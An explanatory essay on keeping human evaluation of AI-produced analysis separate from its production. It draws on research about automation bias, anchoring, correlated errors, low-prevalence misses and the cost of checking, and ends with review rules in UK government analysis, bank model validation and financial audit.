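# Separating the production of AI analysis from its human evaluation

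## Producing an analysis and evaluating it: the roles and the terms

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a spreadsheet, to work through a task of many steps. Companies, hospitals and governments now use agents and simpler AI systems to produce analysis that people used to produce. They usually expect a person to catch the mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Separating production from evaluation means keeping that person's check apart from the making of the analysis. The kind of separation can be unclear because people call several quite different arrangements "independent".

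Suppose an official in an energy ministry needs a report on the market for household heat pumps. She gives the task to an AI agent, which searches for sources, copies sales figures and prices, calculates a growth rate and drafts twenty pages. The official reads the draft, asks for more on rural homes and tells the agent to drop a trade association's forecast that she distrusts. The agent writes a second draft. A colleague reads it, the head of the unit signs it, and the ministry uses it to set a subsidy.

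The agent is the producer. Production covers choosing sources, extracting facts, reasoning and drafting. The official is the requester, though she also did a little of the production when she threw out the forecast, and requesters who steer an agent closely may do a lot of it. The colleague is the evaluator, who decides whether a finished or partial analysis is correct and fit to use. A report can be unfit even if every figure is right, because it may answer the wrong question. The head of the unit is the accountable person, who has to answer for the report if the subsidy goes wrong. The accountable person may not have evaluated the report, since people can sign reports they haven't read. In a small office, one person may fill all three human roles.

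The heat-pump report is only an illustration, but researchers have studied parts of this workflow. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed people a table from a company's report beside a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was right.

### Three senses of separation

An evaluator can be separate in three ways, any of which can exist without the other two. The evaluator can be a separate person, who neither made the analysis nor requested it. They can have an independent judgement, formed before seeing the AI's answer or without seeing it. They can also have a separate interest, meaning that their pay, deadline or standing doesn't depend on the work being approved.

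The colleague in the ministry is a separate person, but his judgement isn't independent, because he reads the draft before he has a view of his own about heat pumps. If the ministry rates his unit on delivering reports by their deadlines, he has no separate interest either.

If the official instead looks up last year's sales and writes down her own estimate of growth before opening the draft, that estimate is an independent judgement, even though she is the requester and has a deadline on Friday. It covers only the growth rate; she will read the agent's version of everything else in the twenty pages before forming her own view.

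An evaluator who has only a separate interest is harder to picture. One example is someone who asks an agent for the same report to decide where to put her own savings. She steers the agent and reads every draft as it is written, so she is neither a separate person nor an independent judge. But her interest is separate, because nobody rewards her for approving the report, she has no deadline, and a wrong figure would cost her money.

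Breast screening in England shows that a separate person's judgement may not be independent. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and the second can sometimes see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a study of data on 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres, compared the two arrangements and found that second readers who could see a decision to recall a woman for tests were more likely to recall her too. Survey statisticians have long distinguished dependent verification, in which the checker sees the first coder's answer, from independent verification, in which the checker codes the response from scratch. Beck and colleagues' study borrows its framework from research on dependent verification, and an ordinary review of an AI draft is also dependent.

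Software engineers made related distinctions decades ago. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) concerns "independent verification and validation", in which a second team checks critical software, and divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in development and who form their understanding of the problem without influence from the developers, so it combines a separate person with an independent judgement. Managerial independence puts the review in an outside organisation that decides what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the review budget. The last two together come close to a separate interest, although they describe organisations rather than an individual's pay or standing.

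The council also described four arrangements then in use, which show how separation can wear away by degrees:

- In the classical form the reviewers have all three kinds of independence. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for Trident submarines and a different one check it.
- In the modified form the developers and reviewers belong to different companies but take direction and money from the same organisation.
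- In the internal form they work for one company under different managers.
- In the embedded form they share a manager, checklists and meetings, and the council thought this could "only barely" count as independent. It warned that such reviewers might approve a faulty group decision without noticing that they were doing so.

The Air Force told the council that the further reviewers sat from the daily work, the later their findings reached developers.

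The council wanted reviewers to have their own testing tools, because a tool that both teams share can hide the same fault from both. This requirement applies to AI with little change. Errors that a producer and a reviewer, or two reviewers, tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors. An evaluator who checks an agent's growth rate by asking another copy of the same model risks such errors, even if the evaluator is otherwise independent of the agent.

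### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It causes two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting incorrect output, as when the colleague approves a growth rate that the cited table contradicts. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the agent ends its draft with a list of uncertain figures and the colleague checks only those, he'll miss any problem the list leaves out.

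These ideas come from aviation research of the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flight task. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six of them and gave six instructions that conflicted with the instruments. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the instruments were always accurate.

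Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students who faced the same events without the aid. This comparison separates automation bias from plain inattention, because students without the aid spotted nearly all of these events. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they underrated it, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. So a reviewer who says he doesn't fully trust the machine may still rely on it. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, so removing the aid isn't an obvious remedy.

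Skitka considered two explanations for why people follow an instruction that a reliable gauge contradicts. They may act before looking at the gauge, or they may look and then discount what they see. The report tested these explanations with written scenarios, including one set in a nuclear power plant, that made the instruction and the gauge equally visible. Similarly, someone evaluating an AI's report may never open the cited source, or may open it and decide that the agent must have had a reason.

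Complacency is mostly a failure to check. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research that had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An evaluator with four other reports to read fits that description. An evaluator with only one report and plenty of time could still show automation bias by giving the agent's claim too much weight after reading the source.

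Anchoring is the pull of the first figure a person sees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and the figure needn't come from a machine or even be relevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists who worked with and without an AI's estimates, note that some researchers treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but they measure the two differently. For automation bias they count the cases in which a person had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched. For anchoring, one common measure is the weight of advice:

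$$W = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final answer. If the colleague first guesses that the market grew by 8%, then sees the agent's estimate of 20% and settles on 14%, the weight is (14 − 8) / (20 − 8), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is rational when the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, so a weight above zero doesn't by itself show a mistake.

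But suppose the true growth rate was 6%. The colleague has rejected a wrong figure, which counts as a catch, but his replacement is also wrong because the agent's number influenced it. The formula also needs an initial estimate. An evaluator who opens the draft first never makes one, so we can't tell from his final answer alone how far the draft moved him.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overrode it. They also argue that high automation bias necessarily means low aversion, while a person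 free of automation bias need not be averse at all. The second claim seems right. The first fits a single repeated decision, such as identifying aircraft, better than a long report, where the same evaluator might accept all of the agent's arithmetic without checking it and distrust all of its citations.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools. It cites evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The report also mentions a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. This is relevant to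 requesters who later evaluate drafts they steered. There is little long-term evidence.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Each item in an analysis is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is correct** | Correct acceptance | Overcorrection |
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error | Detected error |

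Kahn and colleagues use a table of this shape but label the missed errors "automation bias" and the overcorrections "algorithm aversion". Those names imply a cause. A reviewer may accept a wrong emissions figure simply because he doesn't know the accounting rule it breaks, and being warier of machines would not help him. Kahn and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only rounds in which people could check the answer by eye, and only cases in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. Beck and colleagues use the more neutral terms "undercorrection" and "overcorrection".

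The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects. The overcorrection rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. If the heat-pump report contains 40 figures, 10 of them wrong, and the colleague rejects six wrong figures and three correct ones, his detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and his overcorrection rate is 3 out of 30, or 10%. He judges 33 of the 40 figures correctly, an accuracy of 82.5%. A reviewer who approved the whole report unread would still have an accuracy of 75%, with a detection rate of 0%.

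This problem gets worse as agents improve. If only two of the 40 figures are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is 95% accurate. A colleague with the same two rates as before would on average catch 1.2 errors and reject 3.8 correct figures, so about three in four of his objections would be mistaken. The requester might reasonably start to ignore him, even though he reviews as well as he did before.

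Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows the right answers. Experimenters plant errors or use material that experts have already checked. An office that logs its reviewers' corrections knows how many errors they found but not how many they missed. Facts that the agent left out are especially likely to go uncounted. If the draft never mentions the largest manufacturer of heat pumps, a reviewer checking it line by line has nothing to accept or reject, and missing the omission lowers his detection rate only if someone had already listed it as an error.

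## The arguments for and against a separate evaluator

The case for having a separate person evaluate an AI's work rests on four claims: producers and requesters are attached to the work, a fresh reader makes different mistakes, nobody should approve work if they gain from approving it, and naming an evaluator makes it clear who is responsible. The claim about different mistakes has the most direct evidence, though most of that evidence comes from AI reviewers rather than people. The arguments against mostly concern what the evaluator doesn't know, which skills they lose, and how carefully they check the work.

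### Attachment, fresh eyes and interests

People tend to defend what they have made. When an agent does the drafting, the requester is usually the one attached to the result, having chosen the question and steered the drafts. The essay *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* describes how someone who wrote the prompt and supplied the background can read the output as her own thinking, better expressed, and check only whether it reads smoothly. The essay reports experiments by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, in which people answered short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Those who consulted a chatbot accepted its answer about 93% of the time when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also 11.7 percentage points more confident than people without it.

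Attachment can't explain those figures, though, because the puzzles didn't belong to the people answering them. A colleague who receives the same fluent text could accept it for the same reasons. The essay's remedy is to write down an estimate, or a list of likely weak points, before reading the AI's answer, and a requester can do that herself. So this evidence supports an independent judgement more than it supports a separate evaluator. A separate evaluator does have an advantage by the second draft, when the requester has already seen the agent's answer and a colleague can still form a view without it. But this helps only if someone asks the colleague for his view before giving him the draft. A later section covers more direct evidence about requesters, which comes from software teams.

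Fresh readers can find different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of language models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not check how many of the systems' other comments were valid, and the best system made 512 comments, so the extra catches may come with many invalid comments.

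Reviewers also share blind spots. The eleven systems in Litvak's results each missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors, and all eleven missed the same seven. If their misses had been independent, the product of their miss rates would be the share of errors that escaped all eleven, about one in 6,500. In each of the seven, Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would want, such as a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

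Coming to the work fresh may add little by itself. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares a language model's review in a new session with its review in the session that produced the work. Reviews in the new session caught 48% of factual errors and those in the original session caught 50%, and the rates were within six percentage points for all five types of error. Different knowledge probably helps a reviewer more than not having seen the work before.

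The argument about interests concerns who bears the consequences of a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI's draft of a one-page brief. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who judges analysts by the number of briefs they finish will prefer the second, and whoever later finds the wrong figures will have to deal with the consequences.

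Giving the brief to a separate person doesn't remove this incentive if that person is also short of time. Patent examiners have no stake in the inventions they assess. Yet *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Removing the evaluator's interest in approving a report may also remove their reason to check it carefully, whereas a requester who has to present the report to a minister has a good reason to get it right. If the evaluator's standing instead depends on finding faults, they have an incentive to object to things that are correct. A workable solution is to audit a sample of both their acceptances and their objections, so that carelessness in either counts against them. This takes more time and requires an auditor who can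 tell whether the evaluator was right.

### Responsibility without control

Naming an evaluator lets an organisation say clearly who checked the work. Someone who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to look harder at it. But a named evaluator can become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Their taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

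One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and its designers had left out the indicator the operators needed.

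When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. By contrast, the technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, largely escaped blame when it gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to them that it had delivered nothing. The public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

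Someone evaluating a written report is better placed than any of these operators, because they can open the sources and withhold their signature until they have finished. But they become a crumple zone if they have forty reports to approve by the evening, can't see what the agent read, or can't refuse. So Elish's argument counts mainly against naming an evaluator without giving them time, access and a veto.

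Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, raises a similar worry about whole policies. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, most of them proposed or enacted laws, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green finds that most evidence suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms, and that requiring them to do so anyway makes poor systems look safe enough to adopt. Several of the documents demand "meaningful" oversight, but none of those defines the term.

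In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that the court should have examined the score if it had doubts. Judges' discretion was a poor remedy because judges often override such scores in punitive and racially biased ways. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it merely a second opinion for staff to review.

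Much of Green's evidence about bad overrides concerns predictions. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but someone evaluating a sales figure can usually check it against the source. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms therefore applies only partly to AI analysis, and most to its forecasts and judgements. Green also cites a study of child-welfare screening in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The warning about false security applies more directly. For example, a ministry could buy a worse agent because "a person reviews everything".

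Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This is also a separate evaluation, but of the whole arrangement, including the reviewers, rather than of each output.

### Lost context and weakened skill

An evaluator who takes no part in production starts with less information. In the heat-pump example, the official told the agent to drop a trade association's forecast, and the colleague who reads the draft cannot know that the forecast existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on people who supervise automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) describes how operators normally know a great deal that isn't on any display. Those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator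 who is called in only when something goes wrong has to make decisions with very little information.

Omissions are especially hard to see without context. People may still be better than AI reviewers at noticing them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that language models checking clinical notes are specifically bad at noticing what is missing, and that five kinds of remedy fail to fix this. It contrasts them with physicians in another study, who caught omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients about as often as they caught objective errors. But the physicians caught only a quarter to a third of each, and the two studies used different tasks.

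An office could give the evaluator the requester's instructions, the agent's search history and a list of the sources it discarded. This supplies context, but it also leads the evaluator through the same choices in the same order, and frequent talks with the requester would bring back the embedded arrangement that the National Research Council distrusted. The office could instead ask the evaluator to list what the report should contain before opening it. That keeps the judgement independent but works only if the evaluator knows the heat-pump market well enough to write the list.

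Bainbridge mainly argues that automation erodes this kind of knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of the time were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

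Even a skilled and alert operator would face another difficulty. When a company automates a decision because the computer decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is deciding well, it gives the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's argument is too strong for much AI analysis. It concerned checks made in real time, while someone reading a report can spend an afternoon checking it. Confirming a figure in a cited table is also easier than finding the table. But judging whether the agent chose the right tables, or whether its conclusion follows from them, requires nearly the same expertise as writing the report, so the argument still applies there.

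Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on simulators, and added that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training. Similarly, analysts could write some reports themselves and evaluate other people's. Each report would still have a separate evaluator, but no analyst would work only as an evaluator.

### When each checker relies on the other

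Adding a checker can make the existing checkers less careful. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this happens when the other checker is a machine. Students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small window over each one to bring parts of it into focus, which recorded where they looked and for how long.

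Half the participants worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The experiment had four blocks of 80 boards with 24 defects each. The robot's marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but it missed five defects in the last. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

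Both groups uncovered about the same share of each board, took about the same time and said that they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. A supervisor couldn't detect this from a time sheet or from a log showing that an evaluator opened every source.

The experiment is small, with 42 students in the analysis and only five chances for each to miss something. Loafing could explain the misses, but so could the rarity of unmarked defects, since rarity alone can make people miss things. In the last block, people working alone had 24 unmarked defects to find, while people working after the robot had five, after 240 boards with none.

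In an earlier study that Cymek and colleagues describe, two people checked chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who could see that the first made almost no mistakes checked less often over time and missed more than people who worked alone. People tend to loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what. That suggests scoring the two checkers separately and hiding each one's findings from the other until both have finished. The second checker then repeats much of the first one's work, so the checking takes about twice as much time.

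### What full checking costs

Lijo offers a simple model of when checking pays. Let $\kappa$ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, $R$ the minutes needed to repair it, and $c$ the minutes it will cost someone later if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that a draft contains an error is above

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

With $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, $R$ at 10 and $c$ at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If an outside evaluator needs twice as long to find an error because they lack context, it rises to about 1.7%. If, as in the argument about interests, an evaluator feels only a tenth of the later loss, they behave as if $c$ were 60. Their threshold is then 10%, so they won't check a draft that has a 5% chance of being wrong.

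Figures from OpenAI's GDPval test suggest that checking can use up most of the time an AI saves. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the test's professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper puts the speedup for GPT-5, now an old model, at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if every draft had been perfect, review time would have capped the speedup at 3.6 times. A newer model can't raise that cap unless people spend less time reviewing. These figures assume one reviewer, so adding a separate evaluator when the requester also reads the draft would lower the cap further.

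Checking may still be worthwhile even when it is slow. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with, so it could be worth using for slides but not for board papers. An office also needs evidence that its agent is good enough before it stops checking the agent's work. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

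### How many errors remain

The number of errors that survive review depends on three quantities:

$$\text{errors left} = \text{claims} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

Naito uses the same formula for errors per period. The numbers below are illustrative; the section on checking figures that an AI extracted from documents gives measured detection rates. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors finds 30 and misses 20.

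| Arrangement | Errors in the drafts | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims, 5% wrong, one reviewer catching 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Second reviewer with the same rate, independent misses | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Second reviewer with the same rate, same items missed | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Better AI, 1% wrong, one reviewer still catching 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better AI, 1% wrong, one reviewer catching 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
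| Same as the row above, but 3,000 claims | 30 | 9 | 21 |

A second reviewer might catch twelve errors that the first missed, or none, depending on whether the two miss the same items. The number could be higher than twelve if each reviewer is good at what the other is bad at, as an accountant and an engineer reading the same report might be. Raising the second reviewer's detection rate helps little if the additional errors they catch are ones the first reviewer already caught.

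If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the detection rate halves, the number of errors that get through still falls from 20 to seven. Once the AI's error rate drops below 2%, even skipping review leaves fewer errors than careful review of the old AI did. Critics of complacent reviewers sometimes overlook this. But if the detection rate had not fallen, only four errors would have remained. And if cheaper drafting leads the office to produce three times as many claims, the seven errors become 21, one more than before the AI improved.

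The office would also overestimate its progress, because the errors in its log would fall by 90%, from 30 to three, while the errors that remain would fall by only 65%, from 20 to seven. Naito argues that the volume of work can outgrow the time available to review it, especially where anyone may submit work, as with patents or journal articles, and that hiring only delays this. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years.

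The formula is optimistic because it doesn't account for missing facts and treats every error that a reviewer notices as fixed. In the *EduPanel* study (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos often disagreed with planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings.

### Why detection may fall as errors grow rare

A reviewer may deliberately check less when errors are less likely. In Lijo's model, with the values above, the best amount of checking for a draft with a 5% chance of error takes about nine minutes and would catch 83% of errors. If the chance falls to 1%, the best amount takes under a minute and would catch only 15%. The chance that an error gets through is about 0.85% in both cases. A more accurate AI reduces the time spent checking but not the chance of an uncaught error, until it is accurate enough that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

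This is sensible only if the reviewer knows the real error rate. Lijo tested how a wrong rate affects an AI reviewer. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. In the model, underestimating the error rate tenfold can add 33.5 minutes to a task, including the time spent dealing with the extra errors, while overestimating it tenfold adds about seven.

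People also miss rare things without deciding to look less carefully. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer was present in about 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Rarity was not the only difference, since the radiologists knew the second reading was an experiment, but one would expect them to try harder for patients they believed were real.

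Researchers have several explanations for why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before calling something a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls, and interrupted them after a quarter of the searches to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for others. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

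The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Reading a report also differs from scanning a picture. An evaluator who compares every figure with its source has a definite step to carry out each time, so the rarity of errors may affect them less than it affects someone who reads through the draft waiting for something to look wrong.

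Some evidence comes from work closer to analysis. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this by asking 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI of differing quality. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% of the time with one that was 85% accurate. These results are nearly the same, but Collins's stronger objection is that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had left its answers alone. A more attentive evaluator might not help with a task like this one. A later section formally examines when combining human and AI judgements helps.

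Telling people to be thorough doesn't seem to be enough. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies that failed in earlier experiments to eliminate people's tendency to miss targets when they are rare. These included forced delays, video recording, and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. Using two searchers gave mixed results. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra searches, each containing a target and followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones in which targets were rare. People then found more of the rare targets, with hardly any false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra searches worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets similar to those in the extra searches.

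An office could do the same by planting known errors in AI drafts and removing them before anyone uses the reports. The planted errors would have to resemble those the agent really makes, because planting wrong digits would probably not help reviewers notice missing facts or bad reasoning. Planting errors would also let the office measure its reviewers' detection rate, which it can't do from its log of corrections. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases worked no better than having two people screen each image. Bainbridge also warned against raising a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system.

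Another option is to give the evaluator a list in which errors are more common. Suppose a program compares the 1,000 claims with their sources and picks out 100 doubtful ones, which include eight of the ten errors. Then 8% of the claims on the evaluator's list are wrong, instead of 1%. The evaluator will probably miss the two errors outside the list, which is the omission error described in the previous section, so someone still needs to check a random sample of the other 900 claims.

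## Professions that already require a separate reviewer

Governments, banks and audit firms expected someone to check an analyst's work long before AI agents did any of it. Their rules differ on who may check the work, what makes that person independent and how much of the work they must review. Regulators wrote most of these rules for human analysts and had only partly adapted them to agents by late 2026. Intelligence agencies and software companies have their own rules, which later sections cover.

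### Government analysis in the UK

British government analysts follow *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025). Its first edition appeared in 2015, after flawed modelling forced ministers to cancel a rail franchise award and a senior Treasury official reviewed how departments checked their models. The current edition defines four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst produces it, an assurer checks it and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. In a quick or simple job, one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. This rule is mandatory, though departments can depart from much of the book's other advice if they explain why.

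The rule doesn't stop the commissioner from also being the assurer. With a human analyst this may not matter much, because someone other than the commissioner chose the sources and did the calculations. With an agent, it matters a great deal whether the agent counts as the analyst. If it does, the official who steered the heat-pump report can also assure it, and no one else has to check it before approval. If the agent is only a tool, the official is the analyst and needs a colleague to act as assurer. The second reading fits the book better, because the book makes one individual accountable for each role and nobody can hold an agent accountable. But the book doesn't discuss agents, so a department would have to decide for itself.

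Independence here mainly means that the assurer didn't do the analysis. The assurer could be anyone from a colleague on the same team, with the same deadline, to an external auditor brought in by the department, depending on the importance, size and complexity of the work. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models.

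The assurer reviews the analyst's checks and adds any others they think necessary, but doesn't have to redo the analysis. The checks cover verification (whether the analysis meets its specification) and validation (whether it suits its purpose). Analysts should also keep a log of their assumptions and decisions, recording who made each one and why. This log would give a separate evaluator some of the context they lack, such as the forecast that the official discarded in the heat-pump example.

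The Government Analysis Function treats AI mostly as a "black box" model, whose workings are hard to see or explain, so it calls for more effort in designing the analysis and having experts validate the output. It advises analysts to test a model on data they didn't use to build it, compare a generative model's output with known right answers, and watch for performance that declines over time. This advice suits a model that a department tests once and then runs every month. An agent that writes a single report on heat pumps doesn't produce a long series of comparable outputs to test, so whoever reads the report has to do most of the checking.

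### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, which borrowers will default. From 2011 the main American guidance on checking these models was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. Regulators thought this depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Validators were generally supposed to have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent party critically reviewed their work.

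A bank's validators examine a model's design and assumptions, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. They check the model more than its individual results, so once it passes, the bank may apply it to thousands of loans without anyone reviewing each result. This works because borrowers eventually repay or default, which gives the validators evidence independent of the model and its developers. Someone evaluating a market report may never get such evidence.

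In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The regulators kept effective challenge and still expect challengers to have expertise, standing and enough independence to remain objective. They also warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. But they now hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk function. They say a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

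The regulators have a point about rigour, since a validator in a distant department is of little use if they don't understand the model. But an examiner can check reporting lines on an organisation chart much more easily than they can judge a validator's rigour. A bank that wants to save money can also claim rigour more easily than it can fake a separate department.

In a footnote, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to decide what controls these systems need. Much of what agents write would probably have fallen outside the guidance anyway, because the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces estimates. If an agent summarises a borrower's accounts for a loan officer, the guidance doesn't recommend that anyone else read the summary.

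### Financial audit

A company's managers produce its accounts, and an outside audit firm decides whether they give a fair picture. The international code of ethics for accountants warns of a "self-review threat", the danger that accountants won't properly evaluate earlier work on which they now rely. This warning covers work by anyone in the same firm, so it is broader than the civil service's rule. For example, an audit firm that valued a client's property faces this threat when it audits the valuation. ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* reports that the code's independence rules were strengthened to cover self-review threats from technology. A firm that supplied a client with forecasting software could face such a threat when auditing the forecasts.

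Audits of listed companies, and some others, also need an engagement quality reviewer, who checks the auditors' work. The reviewer can come from inside or outside the firm but can't belong to the audit team. The Australian version of the international standard, published by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), requires the reviewer to have competence, sufficient time and appropriate authority. A partner who led the audit must wait at least two years before reviewing later audits of the same client, because they might otherwise be defending their own judgements.

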